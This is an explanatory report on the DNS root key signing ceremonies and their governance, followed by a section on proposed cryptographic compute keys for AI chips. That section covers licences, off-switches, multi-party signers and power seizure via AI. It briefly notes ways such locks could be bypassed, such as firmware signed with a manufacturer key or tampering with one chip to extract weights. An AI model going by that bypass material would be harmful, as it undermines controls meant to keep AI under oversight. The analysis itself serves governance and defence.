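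PTI also signed keys to cover nine months instead of three, so that it would not need another ceremony until February 2021. According to the log names in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), the three signing runs started within 13 minutes of each other. The original idea was to cover two quarters, but the volunteers' feedback led ICANN to choose three. The volunteers were in effect asking for fewer chances to check PTI's work, which suggests that they feared a failure to sign more than a misuse of the key.

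Signing so far ahead creates a security risk. If each signature became valid at the start of its slot, the last one would have expired on 12 April 2021, 354 days after the ceremony and almost twice the usual limit of 180 days. Someone who stole both the later signatures and the matching ZSK could have forged root records for months. PTI therefore held back the later signatures and released them to Verisign one quarter at a time.

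### Two years without a normal ceremony

The next ceremony followed the same pattern. Pavez (2020), in *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan*, announced that seven local staff would meet in El Segundo on 11 February 2021 and again produce signatures for three quarters, but did not explain how they would get the officers' cards. Pavez (2021), in *SKR 2021-Q4 has been Transmitted to the RZ Maintainer*, reported that Verisign received the first set on 17 February and the second on 17 May. The third followed in August.

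Normal in-person ceremonies resumed only in 2022, according to CircleID. Until then, the officers had fewer chances to inspect the bags that held their cards. Kolkman had worried in 2014 about gaps of a year. There was no ceremony in Culpeper between 14 November 2019 and 14 October 2021, so unless the officers visited at another time, nobody from outside checked their bags for 23 months.

There is no sign that anyone tampered with them. But a long emergency removes this check when a malicious insider could most easily explain unusual activity at the site.

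### What the rules now allow

The experience of 2020 is now part of PTI's disaster recovery procedure, whose latest version dates from 3 October 2025. The April 2020 revision added a section on signing ahead when a long disruption is likely. The procedure also tells staff to have officers send in their metal keys if time permits. The main cases are:

| Situation | What staff do | Is there a new trust anchor? |
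|---|---|---|
| A site is open but too few crypto officers can come | Postpone if there is time. Otherwise use the officers' metal keys or drill the boxes, and sign with the existing KSK | No |
| Neither site is open | Generate a temporary KSK in an HSM somewhere else | Yes |
| Every HSM has failed, but a site, the backup and the share holders are available | Restore the KSK in another HSM | No |
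| Every HSM has failed, and the backup or the share holders are unavailable | Generate a new or temporary KSK | Yes |
| Someone has stolen the private key or worked it out | Destroy the existing KSK if possible, and generate a new one | Yes |
| A long disruption is likely | Sign for additional quarters in advance | No |

Staff first tell the crypto officers that a ceremony is needed. If they drill a box or make a key in an emergency, they film it and produce attestations of what happened. When enough officers can attend again, PTI holds an extra ceremony to give them new metal keys or, if it has used a temporary KSK, to generate a proper replacement.

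PTI must be able to produce an interim trust anchor within 48 hours. If PTI discovers at a ceremony that it has lost the key, Verisign still has signatures for at least 33 days, which leaves at least 31 days after the interim anchor is ready. Under the DPS, resolver operators must get at least 30 days' notice to install it. Resolvers without the new anchor would stop working, so operators worldwide would have about a month to make a change that normally takes years to prepare.

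A standby key could ease this problem. In *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, Kühne and Davies discussed generating a spare key and distributing its public half to resolvers before any emergency. PTI would have to store it apart from the main key, or one disaster could make both unavailable. A second set of facilities as secure as the first would be expensive, and a cheaper set would be easier to attack.

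They also raised the possibility of sites outside the United States. These would help if American borders closed, but with the same number of ceremonies, each site would stand unused for longer, giving a secret intruder more time. By November 2026, PTI still had only its two American sites.

In a declared emergency that the procedure doesn't foresee, the DPS allows departures from the usual controls, called variances. They must be limited to what is necessary for signing, with a proper record of who had custody of the materials and sensitive work left to trusted people. PTI's management must consent to variances, but the crypto officers don't have to. PTI must also document and communicate any variances. Signing further ahead than usual requires approval from Verisign, an outside organisation, and from executives at both Verisign and PTI.

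### Why the officers have no final veto

The crypto officers can't permanently stop PTI from using the root key, because PTI could eventually drill their boxes. The definition of a signing disaster covers unforeseen events beyond the operator's control, and PTI could argue that a mass refusal was one. In April 2020, four officers voluntarily mailed their keys, but PTI's outline had already named drilling as the alternative, so their decision mainly affected how staff would reach the cards.

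The best reason for this arrangement is that names would fail for everyone who uses a validating resolver if nobody signed before the existing signatures expired. If five officers at each site could block signing permanently, they could cause that failure by refusing on principle, and so could an illness or anything else that kept them all at home. A veto would also be a poor way to dispute the contents of the root zone, because the ceremony only signs keys, and Verisign signs the contents afterwards.

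Davies explained that PTI's design aims mainly to prevent undetected access, rather than all access, since PTI can replace the KSK if it knows that someone has reached it. Damage to a deposit box would reveal that someone may have opened it. PTI has previously drilled open the boxes of two volunteers who had resigned.

This reasoning applies better to a thief than to the operator. If PTI's own management broke in and misused the key, PTI would also be responsible for replacing it. Management would also decide whether the situation justified a variance, and would control the filming. The disaster recovery procedure does not require a live broadcast or an outside witness in the room, although PTI arranged a broadcast in 2020.

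Even so, giving up the veto seems right for the root. A wrongful signing would be serious, but engineers could respond once they discovered it, whereas a missed deadline would cause outages by itself. Myasoedov's fear that confidence would collapse doesn't seem to have come true. PTI publicly explained its plan four weeks ahead, and most of the officers who had served through the pandemic were still serving when normal ceremonies resumed.

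PTI makes little distinction between officers who can't travel and officers who can't be reached, which is a weakness. In April 2020 the officers were on a video call throughout the ceremony and could have voted on each exception. PTI could require staff to ask them for consent before drilling a box, and to publish any refusal before going ahead. This would take perhaps a day, which would still leave PTI enough time to sign.

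## Who has power over the root key besides the keyholders?

The crypto officers can delay a signature but can't permanently block one, and they have no vote on the rules, the contents of the root zone or the choice of a new key. PTI and ICANN staff write the rules, and Verisign publishes the root zone. American law applies to both sites. The operators of validating resolvers choose which trust anchor their servers use, though most rely on their software's defaults.

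### The operator writes the rules

The Policy Management Authority, a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, writes and amends the DNSSEC Practice Statement (DPS). Under the *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) between the two organisations, PTI needs ICANN's approval to replace its general manager or director of security, and ICANN can inspect PTI's premises and systems.

For domain names, the contract separates making policy from applying it. ICANN's bodies for generic domains such as .com and country domains such as .fr define the policies. PTI applies them, and its staff may not publicly campaign for new ones. The root key has no such separation, because PTI's representatives help write the rules that PTI follows.

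ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025), by a team drawn from ICANN's community, found that the contract contains specific DNSSEC requirements, which could go out of date, but doesn't say who has authority over best practice. The team couldn't identify an authority either. It recommended that ICANN replace the specific requirements in the contract with a named authority. Little will change if ICANN just points to the DPS, but if it picks an outside body, the committee will have to follow that body's judgment on at least some questions.

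Those who write the rules for the root key can also loosen them, as happened with the certification required of hardware security modules (HSMs). PTI's old devices had Level 4 certification. When their manufacturer decided to leave the business, ICANN wrote that storing the key in future might involve "adaptations to the security model", and promised to consult once it had a preferred plan. Both PTI's and Verisign's practice statements now accept Level 3 devices, which gives them more suppliers to choose from, according to ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover*. This was probably sensible, since devices certified under the older standards were becoming scarce, but the organisation that needed a looser rule also helped to write it. The yearly audit offers little protection against a lax rule, because the auditors mainly test whether PTI did what its management said it did.

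### Verisign and PTI depend on each other

Verisign signs the root zone every day with the zone signing key (ZSK). When PTI approves a change, such as new servers for .org, Verisign puts it into the zone, normally within the 72 hours the contract allows. PTI may not do this itself unless ICANN authorises it.

A new KSK has no effect on the Internet until Verisign publishes it, so Verisign could block a key change by leaving the keyset unchanged. PTI has power over Verisign too, because the ZSK is useless without the KSK's signature, but PTI can't use this power quickly because it signs keysets months in advance. Just after ceremony 58 in July 2025, Verisign had enough signed keysets to produce a valid root zone until 10 January 2026. If ICANN had dismissed Verisign that week, it could technically have gone on signing for almost six months.

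PTI signs several alternatives during a key change, so Verisign also holds signatures for outcomes that never happen. In a 2026 consultation, Michael StJohns, who wrote the standard for automatic trust anchor updates, was concerned that someone could reuse an old set of signatures after the root had moved on to newer ones, and that ICANN had not described who controls access to them. Another contributor called the practice "cryptographic stockpiling". ICANN replied that this was already its practice and took the concern "under advisement", according to its *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026).

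The stockpile seems to pose little risk. Each signature is valid for only 21 days, so an unused set becomes useless soon after its quarter ends. If Verisign published the wrong set, anyone could see it in the root zone. A thief would also need the matching ZSK to forge anything, and could do most of the same damage with the set in current use.

### What the United States gave up in 2016

Until 30 September 2016, ICANN managed the KSK for the American government. NTIA's *IANA Functions Contract* made ICANN responsible for generating the key and signing with it, working with NTIA and the publisher of the root zone. According to BTW Media's trade-press article *The IANA stewardship transition and the vanishing counterparty*, NTIA could inspect ICANN's performance, change the requirements for later periods, decline to renew the contract or invite other organisations to bid for it. The government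 could therefore have taken the key away from ICANN by giving the job to another organisation.

NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would hand over this role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, governments and users who take part in ICANN. When NTIA's contract ended, an agreement between ICANN and the newly created PTI replaced it. A committee of PTI's customers checks its performance every month, and a review team examines the arrangement about every five years. The community can also start a process to replace PTI, but this is more cumbersome than a government department not renewing a contract, and ICANN is now the customer of a company it controls.

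ICANN remained under the same legal jurisdiction after the handover, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*, and PTI must be a California non-profit, wholly owned and operated in the United States. American courts can still give orders to ICANN, PTI and Verisign. The US government also decides who may enter the country, and 13 of the 14 crypto officers come from other countries.

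The transition ended NTIA's routine say in how ICANN runs the root. To interfere now, the US government would need a court order, a new law or another form of pressure. Most of these would attract more attention than the terms of a renewed contract, though a court can keep an order secret.

### The clause on location

Under section 4.2(b) of the contract, PTI must perform the naming function in the United States and be able to show that "all primary operations and systems will remain within the United States". Section 5.2(a) requires backup sites in at least two separate places, also within the country.

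Although neither provision mentions the KSK, the naming function includes managing the root zone, and the contract lists changing the root KSK as part of that work. It would be hard to argue that the ceremonies fall outside the naming function.

If PTI replaced one of its two key facilities with one abroad, holding ceremonies there would breach section 4.2(b), and keeping only one key facility in the United States would probably breach section 5.2(a). A third facility abroad would comply with section 5.2(a), which only sets a minimum, but signing there would still conflict with the duty to perform the function in the United States. PTI might be able to store a backup abroad, since the word "primary" leaves some room for secondary systems.

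ICANN and PTI could remove the restriction, because they are the only parties to the contract. If a review team recommends an amendment, the councils for generic and country domains must each approve it by a supermajority, according to *IANA Naming Function Review 2*, a presentation by that review's two chairs (Heineman and Koch, 2025). The American government has no vote. The published contract may be out of date. The review team had trouble finding amendments that had already dealt with some of its concerns, and it recommended publishing the contract in its amended form.

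### The 2025 calls to move a facility

During the review, Christopher Hawker called for moving one facility to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland to protect the key from political instability and bias. He made the proposal in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* (Hawker, 2025), a message to a European network operators' mailing list that received no replies in the thread. He identified section 4.2(b) as the obstacle and urged readers to tell the review team that ICANN should change it.

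On 14 April, George Michaelson, a crypto officer at Culpeper, asked the team for a formal public review of whether to have a site outside the United States, and was willing to accept that the answer might be no (Michaelson, 2025, *A response to "Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report"*). He stressed that he was writing in a private capacity and had "the utmost respect" for the staff. His private correspondence from the early years suggested that ICANN had considered a foreign site but had not found it expedient, and he knew of no way to get that decision reviewed.

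Michaelson suggested Geneva or Singapore, where ICANN already has offices. He wrote that replacing an existing site would leave the routine unchanged, whereas adding one would mean rethinking how often PTI uses each. He thought travel costs would stay about the same. He favored a move mainly because including the rest of the world in more than the volunteer roles would help people see ICANN as independent and fair, and because immigration rules might prevent enough volunteers from reaching the United States. PTI could then return to its pandemic methods, but he expected people to lose trust if these became routine.

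The team received eight submissions and ruled Michaelson's out of scope. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) promised to pass it on to the relevant authorities, but described its subject as practices related to the HSM and the security of the trust anchor, without mentioning location. A draft of the team's final report linked to the original letter and reproduced its beginning and end. The draft left out, possibly through a copying error, the paragraphs in which Michaelson asked for the review, suggested the two cities and raised the visa problem, so anyone who read only the draft would not have known what he wanted.

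The ruling on scope is debatable. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* explains that such a review considers whether the contract still meets customers' needs and whether to amend it, which could cover a clause on location. But Michaelson didn't mention the contract, and Hawker, who did, was not among the eight people and groups that commented. The groups representing registries, PTI's direct customers, didn't ask for a move either.

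ICANN's board approved the team's four recommendations on 14 September 2025. In January 2026 a planning group gave them top priority, and ICANN has since started work on them and on "two comments" from the report. One is presumably Michaelson's, since the team forwarded only two. ICANN has not announced a decision on location.

### What a foreign site would change

A site in Geneva would make it harder for one country to stop the ceremonies. If the United States refused entry to most of the volunteers, PTI could sign in Switzerland with the seven officers assigned there, as long as its staff could travel.

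Having sites in two countries would increase the risk of misuse, because either government could seize a site and get both the key and the cards that activate it. People would probably notice a seizure, and PTI would then have to replace the key.

Verisign would also remain under American law after a move, so the American government could still order it to redirect a country's domain. Michaelson's concern about travel is therefore a better reason for a foreign site than the hope of protecting the root from political bias, because a change in visa policy could keep the officers away with as little warning as the pandemic did.

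### How resolvers accept a new key

The power of PTI, Verisign and the American government ultimately depends on resolvers trusting the KSK. No law requires this in most places, and an operator can put any key it likes in its trust anchor file. In practice the software usually decides, following a standard called RFC 5011. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes its central rule, which is that a resolver must wait at least 30 days before it trusts a new key. For KSK-2024, the process worked like this:

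1. On 11 January 2025, Verisign added KSK-2024 to the root's keyset, which KSK-2017 continued to sign.
2. A resolver fetched the keyset, checked it with KSK-2017, noticed the new key and started a timer.
3. It kept checking for 30 days. If a validly signed keyset had arrived without the new key, the resolver would have cancelled the timer.
4. After the 30 days it added KSK-2024 to its trust anchors.

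If someone stole the current KSK and used it to introduce a key of their own, the wait would give PTI a month to notice and get the false key out of circulation. But no step requires anyone running the resolver to approve a new key, or even to know about it.

A resolver operator who distrusted KSK-2024, perhaps because they doubted how PTI had generated it, could have turned off automatic updates and kept only KSK-2017. From 11 October 2026 the resolver would have rejected every answer that depended on the root's signature, and its users would have complained within minutes. The operator could then have turned off validation or installed a separate anchor for each signed domain, as people did before 2010.

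None of these choices would give the operator a different root key, because nobody else publishes a signed root for it to use. A single operator that refuses therefore hurts its own users and barely affects ICANN. If many large operators refused together before a change, ICANN would probably have to postpone it. They would need to organise this among themselves, and in the meantime their servers would be adding the new key under RFC 5011.

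People who write and package resolver software have more influence than most operators, because many systems get their trust anchors with the software. When KSK-2024 was ready, IANA asked software vendors and package maintainers to begin distributing it. A developer who omitted the new key would affect everyone who installed that version and didn't get the key some other way.

### The change that waited a year

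ICANN planned the first replacement of the root KSK for October 2017. Shortly before, resolvers had begun using a new feature to report their trust anchors to the root servers. Wessels and Arends (2026), engineers at Verisign and ICANN, recall that the reports came from a fairly small group of resolvers and made little sense. Some resolvers listed keys that the root had never used. Others seemed to have the new key and then only the old one, possibly because several resolvers shared an address.

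ICANN postponed the change for a year while staff investigated the reports and contacted operators who seemed to lack the new key and software developers who had neglected to add it. ICANN switched to KSK-2017 on 11 October 2018, with a few disruptions that Wessels and Arends blame on poor preparation and configuration.

The postponement is the best evidence that resolver operators have some collective power over the key. ICANN would not risk cutting off an unknown number of users, even though nobody had formally objected. But most of those resolvers were unprepared, or only appeared to be, and their operators weren't refusing anything. They also delayed the change but did not influence which key ICANN chose.

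Resolvers can be slow to drop old keys too. ICANN revoked KSK-2010 in 2019, yet Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still had it in 2026. Anyone with a secret copy of that key could in principle deceive those resolvers.

### Who was ready in October 2026?

Before KSK-2024 took over, engineers had two ways to estimate how many resolvers would accept it, which gave very different results. According to Wessels and Arends, more than 95% of the resolvers that report to the root servers had the new key about 500 days after Verisign first published it. That share grew in a pattern closely matching the first key change.

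This figure covers only resolvers that send reports, and it counts a server with millions of users the same as one on somebody's laptop. APNIC therefore tried to count users by placing test links in online advertisements and checking which ones people's computers could open. Some links contained names that a resolver should answer only if it trusts a particular key, and others contained names that it should answer only if it doesn't.

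In April 2026, this test suggested that only about 17% of users behind validating resolvers had a resolver that trusted KSK-2024. APNIC thought the result improbable. The test relies on resolvers returning an error, but an error often prompts a computer to try another resolver, which may give a different answer. After APNIC added another check, the share with the new key fell to 12%, while 7% appeared to have resolvers that didn't trust it. The rest gave no clear result. APNIC concluded that "we just don't know" whether resolvers in general had learned the new key.

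Most of the 7% was probably measurement error, though some operators may have fixed their systems over the summer. APNIC estimates that about 35% of Internet users depend entirely on validating resolvers. If 7% of those users had lacked the new key when the change took place on 11 October, about 2.5% of all users, or well over 100 million people, would have lost access to domain names, but no outage on that scale occurred.

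According to JPRS, ICANN announced that the key change had gone as planned, but that some systems had been affected and it was still assessing those cases. The trouble with mail servers on older Ubuntu versions resembles the failures of poorly prepared systems in 2018. There is no sign that any operator deliberately rejected the key.

Verisign is due to publish KSK-2017 marked as revoked on 11 January 2027. Resolvers that follow RFC 5011 will stop trusting the key as soon as they see the mark. After that, PTI and Verisign can't go back to KSK-2017, because a revoked key must not be used again. Resolvers that have only the old key should already have failed when the key changed in October, so the revocation will probably cause fewer new problems than the change did.

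### A new signing algorithm

ICANN's next plan requires more of resolvers, because it changes the signature algorithm as well as the key. The root has used RSA since 2010. In February 2026, ICANN opened a consultation on moving to ECDSA P-256, which has much shorter keys and signatures. Major resolver software already supports it, and many top-level domains use it. A security review in 2021 recommended that ICANN plan for a change of algorithm.

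The proposal has eight phases, from 2027 to 2030:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| AA | PTI generates an ECDSA KSK at one site |
| BB | PTI copies it to the other site |
| CC | PTI makes the first ECDSA signatures, for use in the next quarter |
| DD | Verisign publishes ECDSA signatures, but not yet the keys |
| EE | Verisign publishes both kinds of key and signature for almost two years |
| FF | PTI and Verisign revoke the RSA KSK, and remove it from the root zone 70 days later |
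| GG | PTI destroys the RSA KSK at one site |
| HH | PTI destroys it at the other site |

The root's answers are longer when they carry both kinds of signature. Many servers limit a reply to 1,232 bytes, and if an answer exceeds that, the resolver has to ask again over a slower type of connection. To save space, Verisign would shorten its RSA ZSK from 2,048 bits to 1,536 for about three years.

This was the most controversial part. Critics estimated that it would reduce the key's strength from about 112 bits to 90–96. Each lost bit halves the work needed to break the key, so an attack would become 65,000 to 4 million times easier. ICANN replied that an attacker would have only about 110 days before Verisign replaced the key, too little time with current capabilities. Its Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) agreed, but asked for an independent estimate of what such an attack would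 cost. ICANN considered the existing reasoning sufficient and did not include the estimate in its next steps. ICANN should reconsider, since a published figure would let outsiders check the main argument for accepting a weaker key.

StJohns and several others wanted Verisign to switch the ZSK to ECDSA first, which would avoid the shorter RSA key. ICANN and SSAC objected that this would break a DNSSEC rule on combining algorithms. Popular resolvers would probably still work, but older ones might reject the root. StJohns also thought 70 days was too short to publish the revoked key, because resolvers might keep an earlier copy of the keyset for weeks. ICANN kept the 70 days, arguing that such copies last for days rather than weeks.

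SSAC asked why phase EE should take two years when RFC 5011 requires only 30 days. ICANN answered that some operators install trust anchors by hand or wait for a software release, which can take months or years. It also declined to use resolvers' reports to decide when to move on. After the previous revocation, the reports had at first suggested that fewer resolvers relied on the old key, but then traffic gradually rose again.

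ICANN received 12 submissions, four of them with concerns or objections, and announced in May 2026 that it would proceed without structural changes. It promised to publish criteria for moving from one phase to the next and to release software that simulates the change. Phase AA is due to begin in the second quarter of 2027. ICANN noted that resolver developers and operators had not responded, and said it would ask them directly. Unless they object before the new key appears in the root zone, most of their servers will begin to trust it 30 days later.

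## What would keys to AI compute be?

An AI compute key is a proposed cryptographic credential that a set of AI chips would need in order to run, or to run a particular job. If several parties each held a key, and the chips needed signatures from most of them, no single party could use the chips. Researchers have discussed this idea in some detail since 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found no prototype of a system with several signers.

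### Why control the chips?

Developers train the most capable AI models on huge numbers of specialised chips, sometimes more than 100,000 at once, and also need many chips to run the finished models for millions of users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and large clusters of them use enough electricity to be noticeable. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), only about 1 in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so controls on these chips could leave phones and laptops alone.

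Most of the proposals aim to stop smuggling, prevent dangerous training runs or enforce a treaty between states. Another reason to want compute keys is that AI could concentrate power in a few hands. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, mention mass surveillance, and automation that leaves people dependent on companies and governments. Until now, anyone trying to seize power has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom might refuse. Someone with sole control of enough chips could use AI systems for much of that work, but if the key to those chips were shared, they would need the consent of the other keyholders.

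Sastry and colleagues compared shared control of AI chips to permissive action links, the locks that stop one person from arming a nuclear weapon alone. They called the idea "speculative" and thought that only extreme circumstances might justify it. They noted that it would make it harder for one party to act alone, but would also give every party with a veto enormous power over a technology that many others depend on.

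### How a chip would check a licence

The simplest design is offline licensing, which *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) worked out for existing chips. A licence is a small signed file that lists the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles that chip may run, and its own serial number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip rejects serial numbers it has already used, so it needs secure memory to record them.

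A later design by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoids the need for this memory by using a nonce, a random number that the chip uses only once:

1. When someone switches the chip on, its allowance is zero.
2. The chip generates a nonce, which its owner sends to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits.
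5. If the signature and nonce are correct, the chip increases its allowance by a set amount, then subtracts one for each operation.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

An old licence cannot be reused because the next nonce will be different. Licences have to expire because an owner could hide a chip in a shielded building and block any order to switch it off. With expiring licences, the issuer can shut down the chip just by not sending new ones.

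The designers could require several signers by storing several public keys in the chip and setting an m-of-n threshold for valid signatures. In the 2024 paper, Petrie suggested requiring signatures from all regulators or from a fraction of them, such as two thirds. With nine regulators, a two-thirds threshold would require six signatures.

Each signer would have to decide which clusters to approve and leave a computer to sign the licences, because there would be too many to examine individually. The off-switch design divides the lock into thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block needs its own licence. In one calculation, Petrie assumed a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which makes two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Anyone who took over the signing computer could sign licences without the signer's approval.

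The blocks are meant to make tampering difficult. Each controls a small but necessary function, such as sending data one way or another, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the chip. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie mainly aimed to defeat a secret billion-dollar project to unlock chips on a large scale. Resisting a government that openly attacked chips in its possession was a more ambitious goal.

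The two designs also differ in who could get around the signers. The 2024 version stores the regulators' public keys in firmware, the basic software built into the chip, and the manufacturer signs each firmware update. Petrie acknowledged that someone with the manufacturer's signing key could install firmware without the restriction. The manufacturer could therefore bypass the regulators, however many had to sign. The 2025 version prevents this by putting the public keys permanently into the circuits, but nobody could replace a stolen key without replacing the chips. If the signers lost too many of their private keys, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposed keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

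### Training runs, clusters and model weights

The proposals use similar cryptography for quite different decisions. Belfield, like Sastry and colleagues, describes a version in which the parties approve individual training runs. The chips start only after every party has signed the workload, an arrangement Belfield calls "akin to distributing a veto". To decide sensibly, the signers would need to know what the developer plans to train, and developers guard those details closely. Sastry and colleagues suggested strictly limiting what the signers see, or using zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement about the run is true without revealing anything else.

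The chip would also have to recognise the approved run, which is much harder than counting clock cycles. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a second processor for this. It would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and block anything that broke the rules. They call the combination a flexHEG. They were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early ones to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

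A licence for a cluster covers everything its chips do, from training a model to answering customers' questions. The signers wouldn't need to know the details of each job. But if they refused to renew it, they would also stop any harmless services that depended on the cluster.

Keys could also control access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Petrie and colleagues describe how flexHEG devices could encrypt the weights so that only approved devices could decrypt them. Belfield separately proposes a "release gate", under which regulators would use test results to decide whether a company may deploy a model. The release gate is an ordinary legal permission and needs no cryptographic key.

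| What the signers approve | What happens if they refuse | What someone with the chips could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The run doesn't start | Use the models they already have |
| Further use of a cluster | The chips stop when the current licence runs out | Anything, until then |
| Sending weights to other chips | The model stays where it is | Run it on chips that already have approval |

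Approving training runs would do the least to prevent a seizure of power, because someone who already had a capable model wouldn't need to train another. Licences for clusters would be more useful, provided they expired quickly. The off-switch paper suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop the chips. The usual example in the flexHEG proposals is a compulsory firmware update every three months, which could leave plenty of time for a coup.

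Model weights are the hardest to protect. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) pointed out that a developer would have to tamper with many chips to break rules on training, but a thief might need to tamper with only one to extract a model. The thief could then run the model on chips without any lock.

### What exists in chips today

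Some of the components are already on sale. The H100 checks that its firmware comes from the manufacturer and can stop owners from reinstalling an older version. From Nvidia's public documentation, Petrie inferred in 2024 that the H100 had the most important features for offline licensing, though it was unclear how much secure memory was free. According to Ansari, the chip also has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a determined owner might be able to tamper with them. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which already sells customers licences to unlock extra functions in chips they own. Making such a lock strong enough to resist a rich and determined owner is still an unsolved problem.

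Petrie estimated in 2024 that a manufacturer could introduce firmware licensing within a year, but none appears to have done so. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari put built-in off-switches on the third level, "requires R&D", and approval of training runs by several parties on the lowest. Basic questions about such approval were still unanswered, including how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers and what to do when one doesn't respond.

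New hardware would also take years to spread. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allowed one to four years to add the mechanism to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for those chips to replace older ones at the frontier of AI. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, they would have finished between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. Retrofitted parts or new firmware would be faster to deploy but easier to defeat.

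Companies and lawmakers have so far concentrated on where chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software verifies the identity and location of chips for US government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from how long messages take to arrive (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). In April, Ansari had rated this kind of location check "near-term", one level below deployable.

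The US Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, such as location signals or inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements.

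Location checks would do little about concentrated power. They can show that a chip is in the right country, but they don't limit what its owner does with it. The bill's requirement also applies only to chips sent abroad, so an American company could comply and still have sole control of a million chips at home.

### Who would sign?

The technical papers mostly leave open who would make authorisation decisions. In the off-switch paper, Petrie calls these decisions "out of scope" in a footnote, and gives domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as examples of who might make them. The 2024 paper doesn't specify the regulator but advises against giving the role to chip manufacturers, because they might approve licences to avoid bad publicity. O'Gara and colleagues call the issuing of licences "primarily a policy question". Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators,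 independent auditors or an international body. Belfield refers only to "all parties".

Aarne and Petrie go furthest, imagining in an appendix a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, who would all have to sign any change to the rules that flexHEG chips enforce. Smaller states could share one approver. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would then lock unless the approvers had signed an update.

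Under this arrangement, one approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But if there were three approvers and an extension took two signatures, any two could still coerce the third. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. One remedy they suggest is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it can't issue conflicting approvals.

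Aarne and Petrie also considered voting, with *k* of *n* votes needed for a change. They expected major states to insist on enough votes to block any change. They put this at *n* − *k* votes, but blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1. A state could divide its votes among independent representatives, but they thought the state would probably force its representatives to vote together.

A milder safeguard would be a permanent set of basic rules that applied whenever the approvers failed to agree. Chips could keep running small jobs or approved models, so a refusal would do less damage. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights but expect that they would be very difficult to build into early versions.

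None of these proposals explains how a state or regulator would choose the people who hold the keys, how long they would serve, whether they could refuse an order from their own government, or who would replace them if they were ill or under arrest. These details matter most if the person trying to seize power already runs a government. That government's key would then offer no protection, so safety would depend on signers it didn't control. A major power would have to let foreigners or independent citizens switch off its most valuable computers. Aarne and Petrie expected major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

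## What does the root key ceremony suggest for AI compute keys?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the DNS root key ceremony and keys to AI compute. The comparison below is therefore an inference from the record of the ceremony, which has run since 2010, and from proposals for compute keys that nobody has built.

The closest published debate is about institutions. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, asked in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* whether ICANN's way of bringing companies, engineers and governments together could also guide AI governance. A reply, CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, objected that Mok had overlooked more than a dozen cases in ICANN's Independent Review Process, through which outsiders can challenge its decisions. Researchers who write about chips have looked elsewhere for precedents.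 Sastry and colleagues, for example, chose the locks on nuclear weapons.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made the proposal closest to the root's routine. His *d/acc* (2025) proposes that industrial AI chips would stop unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed every week. The signatures would cover every chip at once, so nobody could approve one device without approving the rest. Buterin wanted to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

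### What a compute scheme could copy

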